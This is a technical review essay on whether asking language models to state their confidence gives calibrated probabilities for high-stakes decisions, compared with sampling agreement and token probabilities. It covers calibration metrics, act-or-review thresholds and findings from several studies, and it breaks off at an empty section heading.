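# Whether prompting alone gives calibrated uncertainty in high-stakes language model predictions, compared with sampling

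## What calibrated confidence is and what a high-stakes decision needs from it

A language model's uncertainty is calibrated when the confidence attached to its answers matches how often those answers are right. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of text. People now use these programs to answer questions in medicine, law and finance, where acting on a wrong answer can do serious damage. Users have two main ways to judge how much to trust an answer. They can ask the model, in the prompt, for the probability that its answer is right, which adds a few words of output. Or they can sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree, which requires running the model several times.

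When the Guardian tested health searches on Google, the AI-written summary above the results advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said following it "could be really dangerous", as Search Engine Journal reported. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, also lists dangerous advice to liver patients. Google disputed the reporting and said the "vast majority" of its summaries are factual and helpful.

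Even if Google is right that the vast majority of answers are accurate, a patient who reads a plain instruction to avoid fat cannot tell whether it is one of the accurate ones. A trustworthy probability beside the instruction would make even a wrong answer usable, because a sensible patient who saw 60% would call the dietitian before following it. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) that an answer to a medical question is not actionable without a confidence estimate, and is dangerous to act on if that estimate is falsely high.

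### Where a confidence can come from

The most visible signal is stated confidence (called "verbalized confidence" in the literature), a number the model writes in its reply when the prompt asks for one.

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the token probabilities of the answer it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer. When the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, such as "C", the probability of that letter serves as the model's confidence.

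Measuring the spread of repeated samples requires no access to the model's internals. The user runs the same question K times with some randomness and calculates the share of runs that give the same answer. This share is called agreement, or self-consistency. For example, if seven out of ten answers match, the agreement is 0.7.

The signals measure different things. Token probabilities reflect how likely the wording is, which can be high even when the claim is false. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where each word follows naturally from the one before. Some companies also don't release these probabilities, so *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) had to leave Claude and Gemini out of its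 tests on medical licensing questions. A model can do well on one signal and badly on another, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes, so calling a model calibrated means little without naming the signal. The same paper adds that users, and the automated agents that act on a model's output, see only the generated text.

### Calibration, discrimination and three ways to score them

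A confidence score is calibrated if 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Calibration can only be judged across many answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested, was very overconfident: it typically gave a confidence of 100 but got about 60% of the American exam questions right.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It doesn't depend on the score's scale, just as a thermometer marked with the wrong numbers can still show which of two rooms is warmer.

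Measuring either takes two inputs for each answer i: a confidence pᵢ between 0 and 1, and a mark yᵢ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected calibration error (ECE) comes from sorting the N answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. In each bin Bₘ one takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

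ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

The best possible expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The result depends on where the bins begin and end. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) use ten bins of equal width and warn that another choice would change the figure. A more serious weakness is that anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can push ECE towards zero by giving that number as the confidence for every answer.

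The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score needs no bins. If an answer has a true chance q of being right, a stated probability p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is smallest, and therefore best, when p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

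AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score (s⁺) than a random wrong one (s⁻), with a tie counting half:

AUROC = Pr(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ Pr(s⁺ = s⁻)

Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Bentegeac and colleagues found that ranking GPT-4o's answers to the exam questions by stated confidence gave 0.70, while ranking the same answers by token probability gave 0.87.

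Researchers choose among these measures according to what they want to know. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, on the grounds that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement changes in coarse steps. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), a benchmark set in high-stakes domains, requires a reliable score to have both calibration and discrimination. Model developers mostly publish neither. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

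### Ten answers and two scorers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. Scorer A assigns 70% confidence to every answer. Scorer B assigns 99% confidence to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one.

| | Right answers (7) | Wrong answers (3) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Scorer B | 99% | 95% | 0.278 | 1 | 0.271 |

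All of A's answers fall into one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero. The seven right and three wrong answers make 21 right-wrong pairs, all tied in confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21.

B puts the right answer first in all 21 pairs. But its ten scores all sit in the bin from 90 to 100%, with a mean of 0.978 against an accuracy of 0.7, and the gap is 0.278. The Brier score is (7 × 0.01² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.271. (A bin boundary between 95 and 99% would raise B's ECE to 0.292 without any change in the answers or the scores, which is the dependence on bins in miniature.)

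So A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which three answers are wrong. B separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but it gives 95% confidence to answers that are never right. A gets the better Brier score, although B contains more information. This is because the Brier score equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit for separating right answers from wrong ones, plus a constant that depends only on overall accuracy, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A's penalty and credit are both zero. B's credit is 0.21, the largest possible, but its penalty is larger, at 0.271.

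B's fault is also easier to repair. With enough graded answers, a user could learn to read B's 95% as "wrong", which is called recalibration. A gives every answer the same number, so relabelling that number cannot separate A's good answers from its bad ones.

### When to act and when to review

A doctor, a bank or a piece of software that receives an answer can act on it directly or pay for someone to check it. Let an error cost L, let a review cost r, and suppose for now that the reviewer catches everything. If the answer is right with probability p, acting on it costs (1 − p)L on average, and reviewing it costs r. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)L < r, which rearranges to

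p > 1 − r/L

If a review costs $50 and an error costs $500, the threshold is 0.90. It rises to 0.99 if an error costs $5,000, and to 0.999 if an error costs $50,000.

When one error is as bad as ten reviews, the threshold is 0.90. With A's scores, the user reviews all ten answers, a loss of ten reviews. With B's scores, the user acts on all ten and makes three errors, a loss equal to thirty reviews. The best possible policy is to review only the three wrong answers, a loss of three reviews. B's scores contain all the information needed for that policy, but they lead to the largest loss of the three because the rule only compares each score with the threshold, and both of B's values are above 0.90. The threshold falls between those values only when an error is as bad as 20 to 100 reviews. A's scores always lead to the better of two blanket policies, reviewing everything or reviewing nothing,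 but a user who knew only the overall accuracy would do exactly as well.

High stakes push the threshold towards 1, where a small error in the stated probability can greatly misstate the risk. For example, 95% and 99% differ by four percentage points, but the error rates they imply differ by a factor of five. Suppose one wrong answer is as bad as 1,000 reviews, so that the threshold is 0.999, and a model states 99.95% confidence for a class of answers of which 99% are right. Acting on each answer unchecked has an expected loss equal to ten reviews, while checking it would take only one. Yet the gap between confidence and accuracy is less than one percentage point, and an ECE of that size would look excellent in a results table.

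Stated confidence and agreement between samples are both coarse at high confidence levels. Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidences fell mostly between 80 and 100%, often in multiples of five. Agreement over ten samples moves in steps of 0.1, so only a unanimous answer passes a threshold of 0.91, and it also passes one of 0.999.

This problem arose in medicine before it arose with language models. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two models that predict ten-year cardiovascular risk, using a validation study of two million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients by risk very slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with discrimination of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated the risk. At the traditional 20% threshold for intervention, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, nearly twice the 110 selected using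 QRISK2-2011.

A score does not have to be calibrated everywhere. The act-or-review rule descends from one that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule only needs the score to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. However, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against Chow's rule when the scores are estimates and therefore inexact, and every signal from a language model is an estimate.

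The threshold for acting without review falls when reviewers make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a threshold of 1 − e − r/L for a reviewer who leaves a share e of answers wrong. If e is 2%, no answer with a true probability above 98% is worth sending to review, however costly an error would be. The cost of an error may also depend on what the answer says, since wrongly clearing a tumour is worse than wrongly suspecting one. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a single threshold cannot account for this asymmetry. Finally, p must be the probability that whatever the user acts on is right. If the user acts on a whole invoice with twenty fields, each right with probability 0.99, p is only about 0.82 when the errors are independent.

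Even a well-calibrated model can leave people with many answers to review. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulate a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding its less confident answers until the error rate falls to 5% also withholds 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss of correct answers is still about 28%, and it drops below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. By their reading of the literature, most published AUROC values for realistic factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In high-stakes use the withheld answers go to a human, so a model that is poor at separating its right answers from its wrong ones creates more review work.

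Ranking answers by confidence is enough in one common situation, where staff can check a fixed number of answers and all errors do about the same harm. A clinic that can check k answers a day should then check the k least confident ones, whatever their exact probabilities. When the harm differs from case to case, the clinic has to multiply the probability of an error by its harm to decide which answers to check first, so the size of the probability matters.

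### Who says that prompting is enough

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2023 over whether asking a model for its confidence yields a probability good enough for high-stakes decisions. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made the main case for it in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They found that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude could state confidences that were typically better calibrated than the models' own answer probabilities, estimated from ten samples per question, and that often cut the ECE by half. They did not claim that these stated confidences were good enough to act on. In the same year, Xiong and colleagues found that models were heavily overconfident when they stated their confidence. Kapoor and colleagues rejected the claim that prompting alone is sufficient, and Bentegeac and colleagues advised clinicians and patients not to rely on a chatbot's self-rated certainty. All four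 groups worked with models that are now at least two generations old. In 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested fifteen newer models and found some whose stated confidence matched or beat a human volunteer's, and five that scored worse than guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

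## Asking the model for its confidence in a prompt

The researchers on both sides of this dispute did not all ask for confidence in the same way, and the format affects the result. The table shows the five common formats, using a question about the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869.

| Format | Sample prompt | Calls | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and probability together | When did the Suez Canal open? Give a year and your probability (0–100%) that it is right. | 1 | Text only |
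| Rating in a second call | Question: When did the Suez Canal open? Answer: 1869. How likely is this answer to be right (0–100%)? | 2 | Text only |
| Several guesses | When did the Suez Canal open? Give four different years, each with its probability. | 1 | Text only |
| P(True) | Question: When did the Suez Canal open? Proposed answer: 1869. Is this (A) true or (B) false? | 2 | Token probabilities |
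| Hedging words | When did the Suez Canal open? Give a year, then pick one: almost certain, likely, even odds, unlikely, no chance. | 1 | Text, plus a key from words to numbers |

Asking for the answer and the confidence rating in one reply takes the least computation. A second call takes more because the model has to process the question again along with the answer. The user can make that call in the same conversation or in a new one. Xiong and colleagues used a new one and called the method self-probing, on the theory that people spot errors more easily in someone else's work than in their own. A second call can also rate an answer from another source, such as a colleague's draft.

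When a prompt asks for four guesses at a year, each with a probability, the user keeps the guess with the highest probability. Only one year can be right, so the probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, and a high probability for the first guess leaves less for the others. The model's answers may break this rule, but the format at least shows the user the alternatives.

P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the answer being correct. The user calculates it from the probabilities of the next token, instead of having the model write it down. If "A" (true) has a probability of 0.68 and "B" (false) has 0.17, then P(True) is 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.17) = 0.8. When a company doesn't release token probabilities, the user can ask the model the true-or-false question ten times and use the share of "true" replies as an estimate. This takes ten extra calls.

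When a model expresses confidence in words, those words must be mapped to probabilities. Tian and colleagues tried two mappings. One used the probabilities that 123 people assigned to each phrase in a survey. The other used the model's measured accuracy on answers carrying that phrase, which requires graded answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead gives the mapping in the prompt, which lists ten phrases with their ranges, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The model replies with the phrase alone.

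### The early case for asking

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, were the first to get a model to express calibrated confidence in words, but they trained the model to do it. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on about 10,000 questions, mostly addition and subtraction. Each question came with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label equal to GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. They then tested the model on types of question that were not in the fine-tuning data.

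The training carried over to new questions, though unevenly. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below a limit, the trained model's Brier score was 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.374 for token probabilities and 0.341 for giving every answer the same probability. On multiplication and division, the trained model scored 0.155, no better than the 0.153 from giving every answer the same probability, and token probabilities beat both at 0.104.

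Lin and colleagues also tried prompting GPT-3 without training it. With few examples in the prompt, the model was visibly miscalibrated. With 50 examples, each showing a question, an answer and a suitable confidence, its calibration came close to that of the trained version. This method still involved more than asking the model for its confidence, because they used a weighted average over the five most probable next tokens instead of the number the model would have written.

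In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) proposed P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, most of them not yet trained to act as assistants. The largest model's token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. It had more difficulty judging its own free-text answers. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50% for typical answers and poorly calibrated.

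Adding twenty worked examples to the prompt improved calibration more than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them improved results on short-answer tasks, but helped less on code and maths word problems. This second method combines asking with sampling, since it requires five sampled answers and a call to judge one of them.

Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models trained on human ratings of their replies, as companies do to turn a raw model into an assistant. These models' token probabilities looked badly calibrated. Flattening the probabilities with a single fixed adjustment largely corrected this on three sets of questions, but users need access to the probabilities to do this.

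This was the gap that Tian and colleagues tried to fill in 2023. Assistant models were in wide use, their token probabilities were suspect or unavailable, and nobody had checked whether the models could simply state a better number. They used 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 school science questions (SciQ) and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. Their baseline, estimated from ten samples per question, was agreement under another name. GPT-4's results show the pattern:

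| Method (GPT-4) | TriviaQA ECE | SciQ ECE | TruthfulQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Hedging words, survey key | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Hedging words, key from graded answers | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

Asking the model for its confidence beat the baseline in every column. On the science questions, however, asking for one guess barely improved on the baseline, and most of the gain came from asking for four. The best results on the two harder sets used the key fitted on graded answers, which a user who only writes a prompt doesn't have. Even with four guesses, confidence on TruthfulQA was off by about 20 percentage points on average, which is far too inaccurate for the thresholds of 0.99 and above needed to guard against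 serious errors.

The advantage of stated confidence over agreement among sampled answers was also mostly in the scale of the scores, not in how well they ranked answers. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by averaging accuracy as a user keeps more answers, starting with the most confident. With one guess from GPT-4, stated confidence scored 0.937 on trivia, against 0.950 for agreement, and 0.843 on science, against 0.820. It ranked answers much better only on TruthfulQA (0.622 against 0.462).

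Their results already showed that the method was sensitive to the prompt. When they asked ChatGPT for its probability in a second message instead of alongside the answer, its ECE rose from 0.068 to 0.131 on trivia and from 0.234 to 0.340 on science. When ChatGPT gave two guesses instead of one, the same change made almost no difference on trivia. Asking it to reason step by step before answering didn't improve calibration. They called this sensitivity an open problem and warned that their findings might not extend from recalling facts to reasoning.

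### Overconfidence on harder tasks

Xiong and colleagues tested that extension a month later. They ran five models on eight sets of questions, including arithmetic, dates, business ethics and professional law. In a plain prompt, they asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no explanation. GPT-4 had an average ECE of 0.180 and an average AUROC of 0.627. GPT-3.5 had an average ECE of 0.377 and an average AUROC of 0.551, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

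The choice of questions explains much of the conflict between the two papers. In one, GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 on trivia; in the other, it was 0.310 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Both used a one-reply prompt that ruled out any working. That matters little when the model is recalling a fact, but on a maths problem the model has to guess, and its stated confidence didn't fall to reflect that.

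They then tried four other prompts: reasoning step by step, self-probing, several guesses, and a confidence for each step of the reasoning. In the last, the overall confidence is the product of the step confidences, so five steps at 95% each give 77%. No prompt was best in every case. Asking for several guesses worked best on GPT-3.5, and self-probing had the most consistent advantage on GPT-4. Telling the model it was "cautious" or "confident" made hardly any difference.

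The step-by-step prompt shows how ECE can mislead someone choosing a prompt. On the school maths problems, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 28% to 80% and cut its ECE from 0.66 to 0.10, but AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. ECE fell because accuracy rose closer to the model's confidence, which was high with or without the prompt. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-4 got 93.6% of these problems right and gave 100% confidence to every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its confidence couldn't help identify the 6.4% of answers that were wrong.

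Asking for several guesses can make the model's stated confidence better calibrated but its answers worse. On the law questions, it cut GPT-3.5's ECE from 0.44 to 0.17 and raised AUROC from 0.51 to 0.59. On the maths problems, however, GPT-3.5 got only 23% right in this format, because the prompt asked for guesses and left no room for working.

### How much depends on the wording

These models are old, but newer ones are still sensitive to small details of the prompt. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) changed only the scale. They asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to give their confidence as a whole number between two limits. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most common numbers made up 78 to 92% of its replies. On a 0–20 scale, every model's confidence separated right from wrong answers better. The gain was modest, with GPT-5.2 going from 0.92 to 0.95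 on a measure where 1 means that no available information is lost. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 left the replies bunched near the top.

Asking for confidence in a different format can change which questions a model appears most confident about. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) put 3,000 questions to each of five small Qwen2.5 models, asking for a confidence number from 0 to 100, one of five hedging phrases, and a decision to answer or pass. If all three measured the same thing, they should rank the questions similarly. The rank correlation was only 0.13 between the number and the phrase, 0.25 between the phrase and the decision, and −0.07 between the number and the decision.

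The models could answer or pass, scoring 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. With probability p of being right, answering scores p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, so it is better than passing whenever p is above two thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 87% of cases, but passed in about a quarter of those. A model with a 90% chance of being right would have scored more on average by answering, so either the stated confidence or the decision to pass was wrong. A user who saw only the stated confidence couldn't have known this.

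*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), by contrast, found stated confidence fairly steady under rewording, with average robustness scores of 0.986 when the prompt for the answer changed and 0.913 when the prompt for the confidence changed. Models of up to 32 billion parameters did worse, especially when they had to choose among hedging phrases. The audit by Ghosh and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters, so model size may explain part of the difference. Both findings can also hold for the same model. If it gives nearly every answer a confidence of 90 or 95, rewording the prompt can leave the numbers almost unchanged but still change which answers rank highest.

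A small shift in a confidence score matters more when the score is close to the threshold for acting. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that switching between equivalent prompts moved the scores of 4 to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8, even though the answers themselves were held fixed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that how much it helps to have a model check its own answer varies with the task and the model family, and in some cases with which of two wordings the checking prompt used.

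### The same answers, measured differently

Prompt wording also affects token probabilities, so it affects any comparison between them and stated confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated this effect by testing five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 settings. They used a single prompt, borrowed from Tian and colleagues, to get each answer and its stated confidence. They then kept the answer, its stated confidence and its mark for correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its token confidence, which is the geometric mean probability of the answer's tokens.

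Mean token confidence was 0.149 when only the bare question preceded the answer, and 0.732 when the prompt that had originally produced the answer preceded it. With the bare question, the expected calibration errors (ECEs) of stated and token confidence differed by 0.304 on average. Using the original prompt instead changed that gap by almost as much, 0.287, and in 8 of the 20 settings it clearly reversed which signal had the lower ECE. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out across the settings. With either text, token confidence had the lower ECE on average, at 0.31 against 0.43 for stated confidence.

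Token confidence ranked answers better after the original prompt than after the bare question in every case, with average AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.568. Stated confidence was held fixed, so its AUROC stayed at 0.702. On identical answers, stated confidence therefore beat token confidence when the bare question was used but lost to it when the original prompt was used. Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess, which alone raised token confidence's AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Four larger models, of up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same shift.

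The figure of 0.287 measures how far a comparison can move with a different baseline. It does not measure the instability of stated confidence, which this part of the experiment never varied. The effect was much weaker when the models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter: the AUROC gap moved by 0.043 on average, and the better signal never changed. The advantage of token probabilities on medical licensing questions, which Bentegeac and colleagues measured with lettered options, is therefore less likely to result from the choice of baseline.

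To test stated confidence separately, Kim and Kang wrote an answer into the model's reply, as though the model had just given it, and let the model add only the probability. Clearly unsuitable answers, taken from different questions, received an average of 18%, so the stated confidence did depend on the answer. It depended much less on whether a plausible answer was correct. The correct answer received on average only 5.6 percentage points more than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. In 46% of pairs the two answers received the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer received more.

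Confidence depended more on how an answer was written than on whether it was correct. On trivia questions with several accepted forms of the answer, the standard form got 11 points more confidence than the first listed alternative, although both were right. When the researchers supplied the alternative form as the correct answer, it scored slightly lower than plausible wrong answers.

On questions a model had got wrong, it also rated its own wrong answer 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answer, and about as high as the correct one, even though the prompt didn't identify who had written each answer. Labeling an answer as the model's own can add to the effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares ratings of the same answer placed in the model's turn and in the user's turn, and finds that chat models are more confident when the answer appears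 as their own. Self-probing in a new conversation removes the label but not whatever made the model produce the answer, so a model that has learned a false fact will tend to rate it as plausible again.

### What to fix and what to record

Anyone who plans to rely on a model's stated confidence should measure its calibration with the prompt they will use, and measure it again if the model or the prompt changes. They should record the model version, the sampling settings and the whole prompt, including the confidence scale, the words that define its ends and any system prompt that the software adds. They should also record whether the model reasons first, and whether it gives the number with the answer or in a later call. If the model replies in hedging words, the record should include the key used to convert them to numbers.

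A second call that rates an answer needs the answer's exact text and its source. Wording and origin both shift the confidence score, so a threshold set on the model's own answers may not suit a colleague's draft or another model's output. Users of P(True) or token confidence should measure the probabilities with the prompt they will use in practice. Kim and Kang recommend that a model score its own answers with the prompt that produced them.

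The rule for marking answers right or wrong also needs to stay fixed. On the three question sets where Kim and Kang compared marking rules, average accuracy fell from 49% to 39% when they required an exact match with the reference answer instead of accepting any answer that contained it. The models' answers had not changed, but the models now appeared ten percentage points more overconfident. Reporting AUROC alongside ECE helps prevent the kind of misreading that the step-by-step prompt could cause.

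Some replies will contain no usable number. When the same researchers asked five models for a whole number from 0 to 100, only 26% of Llama-3-8B's replies passed their check, because it often left out the label in front of the number. At least 99% of the replies from each of the other four models passed. Dropping the failed replies is reasonable in an experiment, but in a clinic or a bank they belong to real cases, so the user should count them and send them to a reviewer.

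## The argument that asking is not enough

Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that neither a better prompt nor a better model was likely to make stated confidence reliable, a question the tests of different prompts leave open. Their first premise is that an answer's token probabilities are a poor guide to whether a free-text answer is right. The second is that there is no reason to expect a model trained to imitate human writing to be better calibrated than the people it imitates. The third is that, in their own tests, prompted confidence stayed badly calibrated as models became more accurate. They concluded that a model has to learn from graded answers how confident to be.

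### Probability spread over many wordings

Kapoor and colleagues accept that the probabilities models assign to lettered options can be well calibrated, and note that this calibration seems to improve as models get more accurate. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) gives an example from American medical licensing questions. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, the answer was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

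A free-text answer is harder because it has many possible wordings. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration-Tuning*, an earlier workshop paper, describe a model that writes that a patient with numbness on one side and degraded vision has probably had a stroke. That exact sentence might have a probability of 0.2%. The model's confidence in the diagnosis is a different quantity:

P(stroke) = Σ P(z), summed over every reply z that diagnoses a stroke

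Nobody can list all those replies. A reply's probability also falls as it gets longer, because each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1, even if the token adds nothing to the meaning.

Perplexity, the inverse of token confidence, corrects for length. It is low when the model gave the wording a high probability. Kapoor and colleagues compared perplexity with the probability of the chosen letter on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, which they ran with and without the answer options. The letter's probability ranked answers well when the options were given, and it worked better in more accurate models. Without the options, perplexity was generally a poor guide to correctness in both weak and strong models.

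The problem of many wordings would affect any model that writes long answers. However, it is an objection to measuring confidence from the tokens of an answer, not to asking the model how confident it is. P(True) avoids the problem because the model's judgement is a single token. A prompt that demands a short answer also reduces the problem, which fits Kim and Kang's finding that such an instruction sharply improved token confidence.

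### A model that imitates people

The second premise does count against asking. A model that imitated human writing perfectly would imitate all kinds of writers, including those who are confident but wrong. Most people are poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, and experts wrote only part of the training text. Kapoor and colleagues therefore thought it might be "unreasonably optimistic" to expect calibrated confidence without a significant intervention.

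In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token of existing text and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose people write "I'm 90% sure" after claims that are right only 60% of the time. The model lowers its penalty by predicting "90" wherever people write it, because the penalty depends on the text and not on how often the claims are right.

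If the text after a question usually contains the right answer, putting probability on wrong answers increases the model's training penalty. Suppose the model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer, counting all wordings, for a group of questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average penalty for choosing between the top answer and everything else is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% cuts the penalty to 0.673. Long training should make such easy improvements, and a model with none left to make is calibrated.

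In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proved the link between calibration and the absence of such gains, then tested whether real models are calibrated. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. The tests covered more than 650 combinations of model, answer style and question set, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, which had only been pre-trained, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small ones were as well calibrated as large ones.

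So imitation can make sampled answers well calibrated, but that doesn't ensure that stated confidence is calibrated too, which Nakkiran and colleagues did not test. Their theory also requires that the model can predict, before it writes anything, how its answers will be distributed. It often can't do this on maths problems that take several steps, and base models that reasoned step by step were poorly calibrated on maths. They were underconfident on school maths problems, where the most common answer was almost always right but far from all the samples agreed on it. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect the theory to fail on questions about common misconceptions, where the training text often contains the wrong answer and sampling would also reproduce human error.

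### What the tests found

Kapoor and colleagues tested open-weight models from the LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families. Each model answered the MMLU questions after seeing a few worked examples. Without the multiple-choice options, the models got roughly 35 to 50% right. The researchers then asked for confidence in a second call, either as P(True) or as a stated probability, with a prompt adapted from Tian and colleagues. They also tried asking for several guesses, but no version was consistently better.

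Among these models, the more accurate ones did not have lower expected calibration error (ECE) with either kind of prompted confidence. Their AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, was slightly higher. But even the best model's prompted confidence separated them much less well than the weakest model's confidence did after fine-tuning.

For comparison with sampling, they drew ten answers per question and had another language model judge which meant the same as the main answer. The confidence was the matching answers' share of the total likelihood. Counting the matches instead gave very similar scores.

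Sampling could give good calibration, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones very weakly. Stated confidence distinguished them about as well as the weaker forms of fine-tuning did, but was generally badly calibrated. In the ten-answer example, sampling resembles scorer A, and stated confidence resembles scorer B. A clinic that can check only its k least confident answers would have done better by asking these models for their confidence than by sampling them, and asking would have cost less. The result supports the claim that asking is not enough, but gives no reason to think that sampling is enough either.

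Two choices in the experiment affect how reliable each half of this result is. Sampling took so much computation that the researchers chose its settings arbitrarily, without searching for good ones, and better settings might have improved its discrimination. They also recorded 0.5 when a reply contained no readable probability. This creates ties, which pull AUROC towards chance, but it probably helped ECE, because 0.5 was close to the models' actual accuracy.

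Stated confidence remained poorly calibrated after temperature scaling, but this is weak evidence against it because temperature scaling can correct only some errors. The method divides the log-odds of a probability by a constant T, fitted on graded answers. With T = 2, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%, and with T = 10 it becomes about 55%. No temperature brings it below 50%, and a stated 100% stays at 100%. If a model states 90% for answers of which 40% are right, temperature scaling cannot lower the confidence to 40%, though a method that could also shift the log-odds might.

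The data used to fit the temperature matter too. In the workshop paper, Kapoor and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 7B to follow instructions, then tested it on MMLU questions with the answer options included. Its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.227. Fitting the temperature on other question sets raised this to 0.310, while fitting it on MMLU's training questions cut it to 0.125.

The marks also contain some error. GPT-3.5 Turbo marked the open-ended answers, and in a check on five subjects its accuracy estimates differed from those of human markers by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 16.8 for simple text matching. The error in GPT-3.5 Turbo's marks makes the exact ECE values uncertain, but it is less likely to explain large differences between methods evaluated with the same marks.

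### Fine-tuning on graded answers

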